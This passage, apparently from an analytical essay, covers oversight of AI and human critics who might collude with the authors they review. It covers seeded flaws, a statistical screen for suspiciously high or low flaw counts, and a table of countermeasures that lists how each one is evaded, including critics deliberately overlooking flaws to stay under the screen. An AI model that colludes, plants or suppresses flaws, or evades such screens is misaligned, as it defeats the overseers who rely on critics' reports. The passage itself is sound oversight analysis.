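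Realistic seeds are hard to make, especially for managers who hired a reviewer because they don't understand the plan. Some flaws in *FindTheFlaws* are mistakes that models made on their own, while others come from experts or from models told to add an error. Recchia and colleagues warn that flaws made to order may differ from those a deceptive model would produce. A critic's success with one kind of seed is at best a rough guide to its success with another. The best model named the specific error in 87% of flawed solutions to one set of mathematical problems, but in only 69% of those to a set of difficult science questions.

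They also found that some models could tell that a solution was flawed but not what was wrong with it. The managers should therefore count a seed as found only if the reviewer names the actual defect. They must also remove every seed before the weekend of the move, or they may erase their own records.

### When one critic finds nearly everything

An overseer can use seeded flaws and past reviews to estimate what share of flaws critics normally find. A critic allied with an author may find a much larger share in that author's work. For example, critics might usually find 60% of the flaws in a piece of work, while one critic has reported 19 of the 20 flaws eventually known in a single author's work.

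If each flaw has an independent 60% chance of being found, the probability of finding at least 19 of 20 is

20 × 0.6^19 × 0.4 + 0.6^20 ≈ 0.00052

or about once in 1,900 pairs of critics and authors. That looks damning for one pair. But an overseer who screens 1,000 honest pairs should expect 0.52 such results from chance alone, which is about one false alarm every two screenings.

How much suspicion the result justifies depends on how common collusion is, which nobody knows. Suppose that one pair in 1,000 colludes and that the test catches 80% of colluding pairs. Screening 1,000 pairs then produces, on average, 0.8 correct alarms and 0.52 false ones, so an alarm is right about 60% of the time. If only one pair in 10,000 colludes, an alarm is right about 13% of the time.

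The calculation also treats all critics as equally good. A critic who normally finds 85% of flaws would find at least 19 of 20 about one time in six. Punishing everyone with such a record would drive out the best honest critics first. An honest critic may also do this well after reviewing the same author for years and learning their habits, or because the author's mistakes are easy to spot.

The count of known flaws can also mislead. If nobody else has examined the work closely, even an unskilled critic will have reported most of the known flaws. The overseer needs a second source of findings, such as another reviewer or the problems that appear once the work is in use.

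For these reasons, 19 out of 20 is enough to justify an inquiry, but not to conclude that the pair colluded. The managers could give the reviewer a plan by a different contractor and give this contractor's next plan to a different reviewer. They could also check the drafts to see when each flaw appeared, and ask the reviewer how they found it. The managers should judge the pair on this new evidence, because the first 20 flaws are what made them suspicious, and counting those again would overstate the case.

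The test will miss a modest scheme. If the contractor plants two of the 20 flaws and the reviewer finds 60% of the rest, the reviewer's total is about 13, which is hardly above average. For the reviewer to reach 19 with ordinary luck, the contractor would have to plant 17 or 18. The test therefore works well only against greedy pairs, and even they can escape if the reviewer deliberately overlooks a few flaws. With AI models, the overseer can collect hundreds of plans from one pair, enough to detect a much smaller excess.

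An unusually low score can point to suppression. By chance alone, a critic would score five or fewer out of the 20 in about one in 620 pairs, but a lazy critic would score that low more often.

The table sets out the measures together. Where no term of the joint payoff for planting applies, it gives the incentive that changes instead.

| Measure | Fraud it blocks | What it changes | Main cost | How it fails |
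|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar authors and reviewers of the code | Authors claiming on their own flaws | s | A few honest reports | Allies and aliases |
| Reserve time for internal tools | Planting | s | Honest finders lose rewards | Author tests the flaw on the same tools |
| Check identities | Aliases | c | Privacy, fewer entrants | A real friend passes |
| Require all variants at once | Drip-feeding | Gain from waiting | Very little | Only the critic knows what they held back |
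| Charge authors or pay quality bonuses | Planting | P | Honest mistakes cost authors more | Encourages suppression |
| Pay critics partly by salary | Planting | R | Less reason to search | Too low a reward encourages silence |
| Hold and recover rewards | Planting | q and F | Honest critics wait for their pay | Weak if exposure is rare |
| Reward reports of offers, run stings | Planting and suppression | c and q | Distrust, false accusations | Old friends, staged offers |
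| Pair at random, hide identities | Planting and suppression | s and c | Central administration | Open bounties, friends who talk |
| Use several independent critics | Planting and suppression | s, and the value of silence | More fees | Shared blind spots |
| Separate AI training and scores | Learned planting | Planner's share of the critic's score | A less specialised critic | Common aims |
| Keep records of changes and payments | Planting and suppression | q | Storage and investigation | Intent and favours leave no record |
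| Seed known flaws | Suppression, idle critics | q | Making and removing seeds | Author identifies the seeds |
| Screen for unusual success | Large planting schemes | q | False alarms | Small schemes look normal |
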